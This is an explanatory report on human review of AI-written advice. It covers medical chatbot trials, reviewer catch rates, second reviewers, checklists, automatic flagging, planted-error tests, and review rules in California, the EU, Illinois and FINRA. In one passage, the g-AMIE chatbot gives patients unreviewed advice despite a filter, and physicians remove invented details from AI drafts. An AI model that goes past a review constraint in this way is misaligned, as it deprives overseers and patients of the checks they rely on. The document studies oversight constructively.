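| Top diagnosis correct (automatic rating) | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Scenarios in which edits improved the diagnoses | 6.7% | 16.7% | 20.0% |

The comparison puts the clinicians at a disadvantage because they had no training in this unusual way of working. Physicians in particular learn to diagnose while they ask questions. All the researchers worked for Google's parent company, Alphabet.

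Despite the filter, six of g-AMIE's 60 interviews (10%) contained some advice, which reached the patient without review. The lapses were mild, and the rater didn't consider any of them "definitely" medical advice. In one, g-AMIE suggested that a patient keep a more detailed log of their blood pressure. But only one person rated each interview, and what counts as advice is debatable. When three raters labelled older AMIE conversations, they agreed on 80% of the replies.

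Review took about 40% less physician time than a full consultation by text. This figure is approximate because the researchers took the consultation time from an earlier study. Physicians probably saved time because they no longer had to conduct the interview, not because checking was faster. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed AI-written reports on 24 cases. They found the drafts about as good as their own, but saved no time because they still had to verify everything. An operator can expect to save time if the AI does work that comes before the draft, and much less if it only writes the draft.

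### Did the physicians' edits help?

The physicians' edits improved the quality of the diagnoses in four of the 60 g-AMIE scenarios (6.7%), made it worse in 13 (21.7%), and did not change it in the other 43 (71.7%).

Edits helped more often when a clinician had written the draft, probably because those drafts had more room for improvement. If the top diagnosis is right four times out of five, most changes to it will make it worse. Vedadi and colleagues add that some of the pattern may be regression towards the mean, the tendency of unusually good or bad results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

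These figures leave out useful work by the physicians, who removed invented details, made follow-up plans more appropriate and added warnings about when to seek urgent care. The physicians also had few options, and in interviews afterwards they said they wanted more flexible ways to contact the patient or escalate the case. Still, the independent raters judged that the physicians had not edited the message appropriately in 43.3% of cases.

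The 93.3% acceptance rate, which matches the first figure only by coincidence, doesn't show that the physicians caught what they should have. The researchers hadn't planted errors in the drafts, so they couldn't calculate a catch rate. But any operator could copy their comparison of drafts before and after review. An expert reads both versions of each draft in a sample, without knowing which is which, and picks the better one. If the expert doesn't pick the reviewed versions more often, the operator is paying for edits that do nothing or cause harm.

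### Later trials with real patients

The next AMIE study had real patients but didn't test review before delivery. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports on 100 adults who chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment at a Boston clinic. This version of AMIE told patients directly what they might have. A physician watched each chat live over a video call, ready to interrupt if the patient was in danger or distress, and corrected any mistakes with the patient straight afterwards.

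The supervisors never had to stop a chat. They spoke up three times, to rule out a possible emergency, to explain when to seek emergency care, and to correct AMIE's claim that a past operation had not yet happened. By the rule of three, no stops in 100 chats is compatible with a true stop rate of up to 3%. The clinic had also screened out emergencies beforehand, and the study excluded mental-health complaints and known pregnancies.

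Live supervision of this kind takes one physician per patient for the whole chat, so it would be expensive as a permanent safeguard. In the study, each patient's clinician also received a summary and a transcript before the appointment, but in 16 of 60 survey responses (27%) the clinician said they hadn't had a chance to read either. The same problem would affect g-AMIE, because its design holds the advice until a physician acts but doesn't ensure that the physician reads the interview first.

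In *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*, Schaekermann and Chen (2026) announced a larger trial, a randomised comparison of Google's conversational AI with standard practice, in partnership with the healthcare company Included Health. Google later confirmed that the trial had started. It could show whether patients do better or worse, which studies with actors can't.

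### A second reviewer

If one reviewer misses many errors, a second seems an obvious remedy. How much a second reviewer helps depends on whether the two people miss the same drafts. Suppose each misses a share m of bad drafts, and the operator stops a draft if either of them objects. Then

share missed by both = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

The first term is the overlap expected by chance. The second is the extra overlap from shared blind spots, where r is the correlation between the two reviewers' misses. If r is 0, their misses are unrelated, and if r is 1, they miss the same drafts. The table shows the result for two reviewers who each miss two thirds of errors, as the primary care physicians in the simulation did.

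| Correlation (r) | Missed by both | Combined catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 56% | 44% |
| 1 | 67% | 33% |

The second reviewer catches a share (1 − m) × (1 − r) of the errors that the first one missed. With a correlation of 0.5, that is one in six, and the total reading time doubles. A second reviewer also adds false alarms. If each reviewer independently blocks 5% of acceptable drafts, together they block almost 10%.

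How the reviewers' verdicts are combined matters as much as the number of reviewers. If the operator blocks a draft only when both reviewers object, the combined catch rate could fall to 11%. A second opinion that can only overturn a refusal, as in Utah's prescription pilot, also lets more drafts through.

An operator can estimate r by giving two reviewers the same set of drafts with known faults. *Errors in visual search* uses a similar method to test whether people's misses are random. Participants search the same images twice, and the researchers compare the share missed both times with the share expected by chance. If two reviewers each miss 30 of 60 bad drafts, they would both miss about 15 by chance. If they both miss 24, the correlation r is (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.25, or 0.6.

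### What hospitals have learned from double-checking

Hospitals have long had two nurses check certain medicines before giving them to a patient, but a systematic review, *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, found insufficient evidence that this reduces errors or harm. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking. The rate with double-checking was more than a quarter lower, a difference of less than one error per 1,000 medicines.

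Simulations with planted errors give clearer results. In *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018) assigned pairs of nurses to check medicines together or singly. Double-checking helped, but only 7 of the 21 pairs who did it found the planted errors, compared with 2 of the 22 pairs who checked singly.

A more recent simulation with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals tested independent double-checking, in which each nurse does the whole check separately. Nurses working alone caught 66.3% of errors, and pairs caught 77.7%. If the two nurses' misses had been unrelated, pairs would have caught about 89%. The shortfall corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5 in the formula above.

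Shared blind spots may not explain all of it, because people can also make less effort when they know someone else is checking, which psychologists call social loafing. In the simulation, nurses with at least five years' experience improved from 63.2% alone to 82.5% in pairs. Those with less experience went from 73.0% to 67.0%, a difference that chance could explain. Shared blind spots can't make two reviewers do worse than one if each works as carefully as before, so if that drop is real, the less experienced nurses must have checked less carefully in pairs.

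Independence is also hard to maintain in practice. Observers at a children's hospital in Sydney watched 3,563 doses for which the rules required an independent double check. Nurses carried one out for only 36 (1%). Usually one nurse told the other what to expect. Error rates were about the same with a double check as without, and each check took the second nurse more than six minutes. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a review of why nurses skip or shorten these checks, lists interruptions, high workloads, the lack of a second nurse and a belief that the check is unnecessary.

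Some researchers would drop the general requirement for double checks. The commentary *Outdated, overused and ineffective* blames social loafing for their failures. It reports that errors, length of stay and deaths in hospital did not increase when mandatory double checks for high-risk medicines ended, based on data from 4,417 children over 40 months.

These findings apply only partly to written advice. Nurses mostly compare a label with an order, while a reviewer of advice often has to judge whether something is missing. But independent review should be easier to arrange for text. Two nurses have to be at the same bedside, whereas two reviewers can read the same draft hours apart, and software can hide the first verdict from the second reviewer. The operator can also record each verdict separately, so that it would notice if one reviewer relied on the other.

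Giving two reviewers different tasks may help more than having both look for everything. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* describes a visual search experiment by Menneer and colleagues in which people missed fewer rare targets when each person looked for a different kind of target. For advice about medicines, one reviewer could check doses and drug names while the other looks for missing warnings. Choosing reviewers with different backgrounds may help for the same reason. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a hospital simulation with planted errors, physicians were more likely to notice a documented allergy, while nurses and healthcare assistants were better at checking expiry dates. A chatbot can also serve as an extra reviewer, and is most useful if it makes different mistakes from the human reviewers.

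### Checklists

A checklist can help a reviewer catch more errors without the expense of a second reviewer, but mainly the errors it lists. In one simulation, ten chemotherapy nurses checked infusion pumps with two versions of a checklist. The old version told nurses in general terms to check the patient's identity, and the new one told them to compare the name and number on the wristband with those on the drug label. The nurses caught 3 of 20 identity errors with the old version and 16 of 20 with the new one, and checks with the new version took no longer.

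The new checklist also had a prominent reminder to stop and consider whether the order made sense, but nurses caught none of the clinically wrong orders with either version.

This suggests replacing "Is the draft safe?" with questions that have definite answers when people review advice. For the leftover rice, the checklist could include "How long was the food out of the fridge?" and "Does the draft rely on reheating to make it safe?" A reviewer who has never heard of heat-stable toxins could still stop the draft if the checklist included instructions for each answer. Specific questions are especially useful for catching omissions, because nothing in the draft shows the reviewer that a warning is missing.

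No checklist covers everything, and people are more likely to tick boxes without looking when the list is long. In the opioid simulation, the median participant carried out only one of the seven steps in the double check. Nearly half checked the dose, but fewer than 30% did any of the other steps. An operator should probably limit the list to the few faults that are most dangerous or that its reviewers most often miss, and put the questions in the order a reviewer reads the draft.

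Some protections are stronger than checklists or second reviewers. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American safety organisation, ranks the two together fourth among seven strategies for reducing medication errors.

### Automatic flagging

Software can check every draft and flag those that seem risky, with a reason. Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built such a tool at Stanford, described in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*. They first listed 59 kinds of error, from misunderstood questions to conflicting instructions. One version of the tool gave a language model the patient's message, the AI draft and information from the patient's record. The other also included as many as five similar past messages with clinicians' replies, to show how the clinic usually handled such cases.

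A physician then looked for errors in 100 of the drafts:

| | Without past replies | With past replies |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the physician's error labels that the tool also gave | 29% | 58% |
| Share of the tool's error labels that the physician also gave | 23% | 44% |
| Drafts flagged (the physician found errors in 57) | 43 | 36 |

With past replies, the tool was roughly twice as accurate on both measures and flagged fewer drafts. But even if all 36 of its flags were right, it missed at least 21 of the 57 faulty drafts.

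The improved tool would probably miss a larger share of faulty drafts in ordinary use than it did in the study. The researchers sampled equal numbers of flagged and unflagged messages, but the tool flagged only 307 of all 1,570. If the unflagged messages outside the sample contained errors at the same rate as those in it, the tool caught at most about 43% of faulty drafts. This is a rough estimate based on one physician's judgement, and many of the errors would have confused or annoyed patients without endangering them.

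A tool like this is therefore too weak to use for choosing which drafts may skip review, but it could be used to choose which ones get a second reviewer. Giving only the 307 flagged drafts out of 1,570 a second review would add about a fifth to the reading, while reviewing every draft twice would double it. Reviewers should ideally reach their own verdict before they see the flags, because automation bias could lead them to treat an unflagged draft as already checked.

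Software can also flag the question instead of the draft. Included Health (2026) tested an assistant that sorts patients' questions into standard, high-risk and emergency, and passes the riskier ones to clinicians. The company reports that during a seven-week pilot with half of its patients, unnecessary handoffs for standard questions fell by 65% and safety remained high. Clinicians read every clinical conversation daily, but only after the patient had received the answers. The announcement doesn't include the number of dangerous questions the software classed as standard, which is the most important figure for judging the sorting.

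### Planted errors

An operator can test how many errors its reviewers catch by mixing drafts with known faults into the normal workload and counting how many the reviewers stop. It can't learn this from any of the measures above.

Airports already test baggage screeners with planted threats. Software inserts X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into pictures of real luggage, and tells screeners right after they respond that the threat was not real. At many European airports, screeners who catch too few of these threats must retrain and pass a test before they return to work, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* by Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022). Screeners at the airport in their study caught 88% of the planted threats.

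That figure could be too high if screeners recognise the fakes. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 of the images, and 34% showed a visible flaw or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The problem was much more common for loose items in a tray (65%) than for bags (8%). Planted drafts also need to be convincing, because reviewers will look better than they are if the planted errors are all absurdly wrong doses. An operator can start with real mistakes its model has made, or have an expert change one detail in a good draft.

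The number of planted errors limits how precise the result can be. Suppose reviewers catch 30 of 40, or 75%. A standard formula for the 95% interval, named after the statistician Edwin Wilson, is

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the share caught, n is the number planted and z is 1.96.

| Planted | Caught | 95% interval for the catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 30 | 60–86% |
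| 100 | 75 | 66–82% |
| 400 | 300 | 71–79% |

An operator who plants 40 errors in drafts can tell a good review team from one that misses two thirds of them, but can't tell whether a new checklist has raised the catch rate from 70% to 80%. A reviewer who reads 200 drafts a day, two of them containing a planted error, would take 20 working days to see all 40.

The overall catch rate can also hide a serious weakness. If ten of the 40 planted errors were omitted warnings and the reviewers caught everything except those ten, they would still score 75%. The operator should therefore plant several kinds of error and report the catch rate for each, although ten errors of each kind give only a rough estimate.

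Planted errors may also make reviewers better at finding real ones, because they make bad drafts less rare. Becker and colleagues had people look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in only 10% of the displays. When the researchers added 50 displays that contained a T and gave feedback on them, people found more of the other Ts without raising more false alarms. A further experiment suggested that the benefit came from making targets seem more common, not from the feedback alone.

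However, the benefit was limited to the kind of target that was planted. When people had to look for both Ts and Os but all the planted targets were the same letter, they got better at finding that letter but not the other. If the same is true of text, planting misspelled drug names would help reviewers spot misspelled drug names but not missing warnings.

The low-prevalence effect also makes a one-off test misleading. If an operator plants many errors in one week, its reviewers may catch a higher share of errors that week than the next, when bad drafts are rare again. Planting a few errors all the time avoids this because the operator then tests reviewers under their usual working conditions.

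Planting faults is harder in advice than in luggage, for two reasons. First, everyone agrees on what counts as a gun, but experts may disagree about whether a draft is harmful, so several of them should confirm each planted fault beforehand. Second, a planted draft could hurt someone if a reviewer approves it and the software sends it. The safest method is to attach the draft to an invented question from an invented recipient, so that no real person receives it.

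## What legal weight does human review carry?

Laws in California, Illinois and the European Union give human review legal force without requiring anyone to test how many errors reviewers catch. In California and the EU, review can exempt an operator from disclosing that AI wrote a text. In Illinois, a therapist must approve an AI-written treatment plan before using it. Under the rules for American stockbrokers, which predate language models, whether someone must approve a text in advance depends largely on how many clients will receive it.

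### California: review replaces the disclaimer

California's AB 3030 took effect in January 2025. A clinic that uses generative AI to write to patients about their health must put a disclaimer at the start of each letter or email and explain how to reach a human. In a chat, the disclaimer must stay visible throughout. The law doesn't cover messages about billing or appointments.

Neither duty applies if a "human licensed or certified health care provider" has "read and reviewed" the message, according to the text of *California AB 3030 (AI Health Care Services)* in AGORA, an archive of AI laws. The Medical Board of California noted in August 2024 that legislators had added this exemption by amendment.

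The act doesn't define "reviewed". The reviewer needs a licence or certificate, but not necessarily in the relevant field, because the act's definition of who can review covers everyone licensed under the part of state law that regulates health professions. So a dentist could review a message about chemotherapy, though other rules on what dentists may do could prevent it. The act sets no minimum time for review and doesn't require the clinic to record who read the message.

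Suppose the physicians at one clinic spend three minutes on each draft and catch 80% of the dangerous ones, and those at another skim each draft in ten seconds and catch 10%. If skimming counts as reading and reviewing, both clinics may leave out the disclaimer. If it doesn't, the state would still struggle to prove a violation without a record of how long the physicians spent on each draft.

The exemption makes sense if review protects patients better than a disclaimer does. A disclaimer does not correct errors, and patients can seldom tell which sentence is wrong. But if a clinic's reviewers did no better than the physicians who missed two thirds of planted errors, most errors would reach patients without a warning. The clinic could also omit the instructions for reaching a human, which patients might need even after a good review.

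### The EU: review replaces the label

Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act offers publishers a similar exemption. Anyone who uses AI professionally to write text "published with the purpose of informing the public on matters of public interest" must disclose that AI was used. This duty doesn't apply if the text has undergone "human review or editorial control" and a person or company "holds editorial responsibility" for publishing it. Fines for a breach can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies.

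The European Commission (2026) explains in its guidelines of July 2026 that an amendment known as the AI Omnibus gave providers of existing generative systems until 2 December to add machine-readable marks to their output. The amendment did not delay Article 50(4), which has applied since 2 August. Article 50(4) also covers texts that a model wrote before that date if somebody publishes them afterwards.

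Article 50(4) doesn't cover most individual advice because nobody publishes it. The Commission's examples of unpublished text include a consultant's advice to a client and a news summary that a chatbot shows only to the person who asked for it. Article 50(4) would cover a lifestyle website's article comparing diets for people with a particular disease.

The guidelines are much more specific than AB 3030 about what counts as review. At least one person with relevant knowledge and professional judgement must deliberately examine the substance of the text and, at a minimum, check the facts. Spell-checking, automated review and "cursory editorial approval" don't qualify. The exemption no longer applies if an AI system makes substantive changes after the editor signs off.

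These conditions concern the review process, not its result. CNET told readers that an editor had thoroughly fact-checked its AI-assisted articles, but more than half of them later needed correction. If similar articles were published in the EU today and counted as covering matters of public interest, a genuine fact-check would presumably still exempt them from the label, even if it missed errors.

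Publishers can show that they review their texts by following the voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content*, which the European Commission accepts as a way to demonstrate compliance. About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July 2026. Media companies that sign can rely on their existing editorial procedures. Other signatories must identify who holds editorial responsibility and keep an overview of the staff and procedures they use for review, but they don't have to document the review of each text.

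A signatory could therefore have complete paperwork even if nobody had read a particular article. That article would still need a label, because the Commission doesn't count merely having an editorial policy as review, but an inspector would have little evidence of whether anyone had read it. Organisations that don't sign can demonstrate compliance by other means, though they should expect more questions from the authorities.

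### Illinois: no treatment plan without approval

Under Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, effective 1 August 2025, therapists may not let AI generate "therapeutic recommendations or treatment plans without review and approval by the licensed professional".

A therapist's approval doesn't make every use of AI legal. Therapists may not let AI make therapeutic decisions independently, detect clients' emotions or communicate with clients therapeutically. They may use it for support such as scheduling, billing and notes, and to draft logistical messages that contain no therapeutic advice. A therapist can apparently approve a treatment plan drafted by AI. But an AI-written message of comfort to a distressed client seems to be prohibited even if the therapist reads and edits it first.

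The reviewer must hold a state licence or other authorisation to provide therapy, for example as a psychologist, social worker or counsellor, and keeps "full responsibility" for everything the system produces. The state can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 for each violation. But the act doesn't set a minimum review time or require a record of the review, so it would be hard to show that a therapist had approved a plan after only a glance. Peer support, religious counselling and self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy are exempt, so a lot of emotional advice doesn't have to be reviewed.

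Federal legislation could still override state acts like these. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes a June draft that would block state laws on AI development for three years. The California and Illinois acts might survive a bill limited to development because they govern how clinics and therapists use AI. In late November, the privacy group EPIC argued that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

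### Stockbrokers: the duty depends on the audience

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is the industry body that oversees American brokerage firms. Its rule *2210. Communications with the Public* defines a retail communication as a text that goes to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days. An "appropriately qualified registered principal", a supervisor registered for that role, must approve the text before the firm uses it. The exceptions include posts on interactive online forums and texts that neither recommend an investment nor promote the firm's products or services.

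A text for 25 or fewer retail investors is correspondence, and firms have more freedom in how they check it. FINRA's *3110. Supervision* lets them choose which messages to review before sending based on risk, though certain subjects always require review. A firm that doesn't read everything in advance has to train its staff, document the training and follow up. The record of a review must identify the reviewer, the message and the date, and "merely opening a communication is not sufficient review". A supervisor who delegates the reading remains responsible for it.

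Counting recipients made more sense when writing a separate letter to every client took a lot of work. A mistake in a newsletter could mislead thousands more people than the same mistake in a letter. But a language model can write a different letter to each of 10,000 clients and repeat the same mistake about how the state taxes pensions in all of them. If each letter counts as correspondence, a principal might not have to approve any of them in advance, even though together they could do as much harm as the newsletter.

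FINRA has proposed to drop its general requirement for prior approval of retail communications, partly because of the speed and volume of AI-written text. Under the proposal in *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026), each firm would decide which communications need approval before use, based on factors such as how complex the product is, how qualified the writer is and whether the text seems tailored to a particular person. Comments closed on 11 September 2026. A change would normally also need approval from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator, so firms have to follow the existing rule in the meantime.

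The notice also contains rare data on texts that had already passed review. Firms must file certain retail communications with FINRA, and a principal must approve each one first. From 2023 to 2025, FINRA staff found that 10% of the 172,898 texts filed after use broke the rules, as did 24% of the 4,501 filed before use. Some of these violations were only technical.

New firms account for most of the 24%. Of the roughly 1,080 faulty texts filed before use, 889 came from firms in their first year. Of all the texts these firms filed, 69% were noncompliant, even though a principal had to approve them, as at any other firm.

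These percentages show that approval by a named and qualified person doesn't guarantee a compliant text. They aren't miss rates, because they don't include the faulty drafts that principals stopped. Later review can also be slow. Firms have ten business days to file after first use, and in 2025 FINRA's staff then took an average of 15 business days to finish their review. A misleading text could therefore circulate for about five weeks before the firm received the result.

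None of these rules sets a minimum reading time or a catch rate. They differ more on the reviewer's qualifications and on records:

| | What review does | Who can review | Record of each review |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 3030 | Removes the need for a disclaimer | Any licensed or certified health care provider | Not required |
| Article 50(4), with its guidelines and code | Removes the need for a label | People with relevant knowledge, or a responsible editor | Not required of those who sign the code |
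| Illinois act | Allows the use of AI-written treatment plans | A licensed therapy professional | Not required |
| FINRA's rules | Allows the use of many retail communications | A qualified principal | Name and date |

### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies on software that helps officials make decisions. His argument runs roughly as follows:

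1. The policies assume that a person can recognise and correct the software's mistakes.
2. In experiments, people do this badly. They often accept wrong recommendations and override right ones.
3. The requirement therefore creates a false sense of security, which makes it easier for an agency to adopt software that is too unreliable to use.
4. When the software fails, the blame falls on the person who was supposed to catch the mistake. The agency that chose the software and the company that built it escape some of the responsibility.

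Green would put the burden of proof on the agency. Before using the software, the agency would have to justify its use and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public or its representatives could then reject the plan. Green was writing about government decisions, not chatbot advice, but a reviewer who must approve a model's drafts is in much the same position as an official overseeing such software.

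### The case for a named reviewer

Defenders of human review can reply that it is better to hold a named person accountable than nobody. A reviewer who could lose a licence over a bad answer has a reason to read carefully, and to refuse a workload that makes this impossible. Someone harmed by the advice also knows whom to complain to, and a court can ask the reviewer what they checked. Without a reviewer, the operator and the company that made the model can more easily blame each other.

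How strong this incentive is depends on how often mistakes come to light. Suppose 0.5% of drafts are harmful, and five more minutes of reading would raise a reviewer's catch rate from one third to two thirds. Suppose also that a miss costs the reviewer $10,000 if anyone discovers it, which happens one time in 20. The extra reading then saves the reviewer an average of

0.005 × 1/3 × 1/20 × $10,000 ≈ $0.83 per draft

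Few professionals would spend five minutes on careful reading to save that much. If every missed error came to light, careful reading would save about $16.67 per draft and might be worth the time. Accountability is hard to enforce for private advice because outsiders rarely see it.

### What the evidence supports

The best-supported part of Green's argument is that people miss many of the mistakes they are supposed to catch. But the share they miss can change: a more specific checklist helped nurses catch far more identity errors. Green's argument is therefore a good one against simply requiring "review", but less convincing against review that an operator has designed and tested well.

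Some evidence also suggests that organisations use review to defend their systems. The Zurich researchers told critics that a member of their team had read every comment, and Utah officials refused to suspend the prescription pilot partly because physicians were still checking every renewal. These examples don't show that either project would have stopped without the promise of review. To test that, someone would have to compare how officials or ethics committees judge similar proposals with and without such a promise.

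It is less clear that individual reviewers take the blame. Deloitte repaid part of its fee as a company, CNET's editor-in-chief answered for its articles, and the University of Zurich warned the lead researcher. But these were famous cases, and a nurse who approves a dangerous message at a small clinic might fare worse. Who is responsible also depends on the wording of the law. FINRA gives the firm final responsibility for supervision, and in the EU a publishing company can hold editorial responsibility. The Illinois act comes closest to what Green fears, because it makes the therapist fully responsible for the output of a system that someone else probably built.

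There is less evidence for the accountability reply. In visual search, filming people improved their detection but didn't remove the low-prevalence effect. FINRA's figures also suggest that accountability has limits, since principals approved many faulty texts even though their names were on record. Accountability may make a careless reviewer more careful, but it doesn't give reviewers knowledge or time they lack.

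The law's requirements mostly determine whether a named reviewer helps people get redress. The European Commission expects publishers to make contact details public for whoever holds editorial responsibility. Under AB 3030, a clinic doesn't have to tell the patient who reviewed a message, or even that AI wrote it, so a patient who is harmed may not know there was a reviewer to hold accountable.

A law could require a named reviewer and still meet Green's demand for evidence. Airports already test baggage screeners with planted threats. California could add a similar test to AB 3030, allowing a clinic to drop the disclaimer only if its reviewers had caught, say, at least 80 of 100 planted errors in the past year.
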